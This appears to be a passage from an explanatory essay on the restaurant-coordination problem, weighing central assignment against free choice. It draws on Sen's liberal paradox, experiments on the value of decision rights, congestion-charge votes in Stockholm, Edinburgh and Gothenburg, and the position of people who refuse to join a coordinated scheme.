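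2. If everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should too. Both men would rather have the prude read it than the other man, so "the prude" beats "the other man".

Each outcome now loses to another, so no choice respects both principles. Sen proved that any rule that respects unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide one matter of their own will produce such cycles for some set of preferences.

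The theorem has little bearing on KPR because the cycle depends on each man caring about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, the prude would leave the book alone, the other man would read it, and neither would want to change anything. KPR agents care only about their own lunch. Choosing a restaurant also isn't a private matter in Sen's sense, because it can leave someone else without a meal.

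Free choice can leave self-interested agents all worse off. Two labourers who think only of today's lunch will both go to the better restaurant if its meal is worth more than twice the other, although both would get more on average if they took turns going there. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Finnis thinks people can escape such dilemmas if they care about fairness and have a procedure for coordinating.

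### What people give up in order to choose

People may value choosing for its own sake, and economists have tried to measure how much. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz paired participants and let one, the "principal", either make a decision or hand it over to the other, the "agent". Whoever decided chose one of two projects and how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely. Their interests differed, so the principal and agent might prefer different projects.

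Each principal stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand over the decision. At that effort, the principal should be indifferent between the gamble from their own decision and the gamble from the agent's. Later, the same people priced these gambles with no decision attached. If they had cared only about money, the prices would have been equal, but on average the gamble from the agent's decision was worth 16.7% more. Most participants had therefore given up money to decide for themselves.

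*The Control Premium* (2014) found a similar result with a different design. Participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. They bet on themselves more often than their own estimates justified, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

The 16.7% figure is only a rough guide for lunch. If a meal you choose is worth 16.7% more to you than an assigned one, an f of 0.63 under free choice is worth as much as 0.74 under assignment, and 0.80 is worth as much as 0.93. Central assignment would still be better in both cases because it feeds everyone, but free choice would be better once f passed 0.86, which greedy learners reach in about ten days. In Barcelona, where a coordinator would save 3% of travel time, drivers who put the same premium on choosing their own route would rather keep the choice.

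The comparison probably overstates how much people value choosing their own lunch. The principals' decisions also affected someone else's earnings, so some of them may have been paying for power over another person. Both experiments involved only a few decisions in a laboratory, whereas people who have to find a restaurant every working day might be glad to have one fewer decision to make.

### A trial in Stockholm and a vote in Edinburgh

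Road charges show how people react to a rule before and after living with it. Drivers can still choose whether and when to drive, so the dispute is mainly about who decides on the rule.

Stockholm introduced its congestion charge without public consent. Before the 2002 election, the Social Democrat who became mayor promised not to introduce one, but her party then agreed to a trial in a deal with the Greens. From 3 January to 31 July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday, up to 60 kronor a day. Jonas Eliasson, who helped design the scheme, reports in *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (2014) that traffic across the ring fell by about a fifth. Support among residents rose from roughly a third before the trial to 53% in a referendum in September 2006. The charge returned permanently in August 2007, and support later reached about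 two thirds.

Edinburgh's council proposed charging drivers £2 a day to cross either of two rings around the city, and put the plan to residents in a postal vote in February 2005. On a turnout of 62%, 74% voted against it, and the council dropped the plan. *Public Acceptability of Road User Charging* (Gaunt, Rye and Allen, 2007) found that car owners strongly opposed the charge, while people without cars supported it only weakly, and that poor understanding of the scheme added to the opposition.

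If Stockholm had voted before the trial, the charge would probably have failed there too. Supporters of assignment can reasonably conclude that people sometimes reject a rule they would come to like. But two cities are weak evidence, because their schemes, public transport and politics all differed. Experience of a charge doesn't always lead a majority to support it, either. Gothenburg introduced a charge in January 2013, and 57% of voters opposed it in September 2014. The vote was advisory, and the city kept the charge.

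Stockholm also shows how much the democratic case for a charge depends on who gets a vote. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own polls, and most voters there opposed the charge. Many of these people drove into the city and would have to pay, but the national government introduced it anyway. A democratic defence of the charge has to explain why the 53% inside the city should count for more.

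### People who refuse

Defenders of assignment can also argue that free choice gives people less freedom than it seems to. Labourers who choose a restaurant at random cannot eat there on 37% of days because someone else got the only plate, and on those days the freedom to choose is worth little to them. If the restaurants are equally good, an assignment gives people a meal they can count on in exchange for a choice between identical lunches.

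Critics can accept all of this and reply that a good outcome doesn't mean people consented. People may not have agreed to a rule even if they would have, and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Stockholm's referendum gave the charge real support from September 2006, but it gave nobody a say over the seven months before that.

People who dislike the scheme can ignore it, since the coordinator in KPR has no power to punish them, but they will eat less often if they do. If everyone else follows the list, someone who refuses will always arrive at another person's restaurant and eat only half the time. The same person would eat on 63% of days in a city with no coordinator, where everyone chose at random. Other people's cooperation therefore makes the objector worse off than before, and joining is poor evidence of consent when the alternative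 is eating half as often.

If all the restaurants are equally good, the coordinator could remove this penalty while losing few meals. Suppose that 100 people in a city of 1,000 refuse to take part. The coordinator assigns the other 900 to 900 restaurants and leaves 100 restaurants for the objectors, who choose among them at random. About 63 objectors eat each day, the same share as in a city without a coordinator, and none of them would gain by going to a member's restaurant instead. The 900 members all eat, so f is 0.96. About 37 people miss a meal each day, all of them people who preferred to choose.
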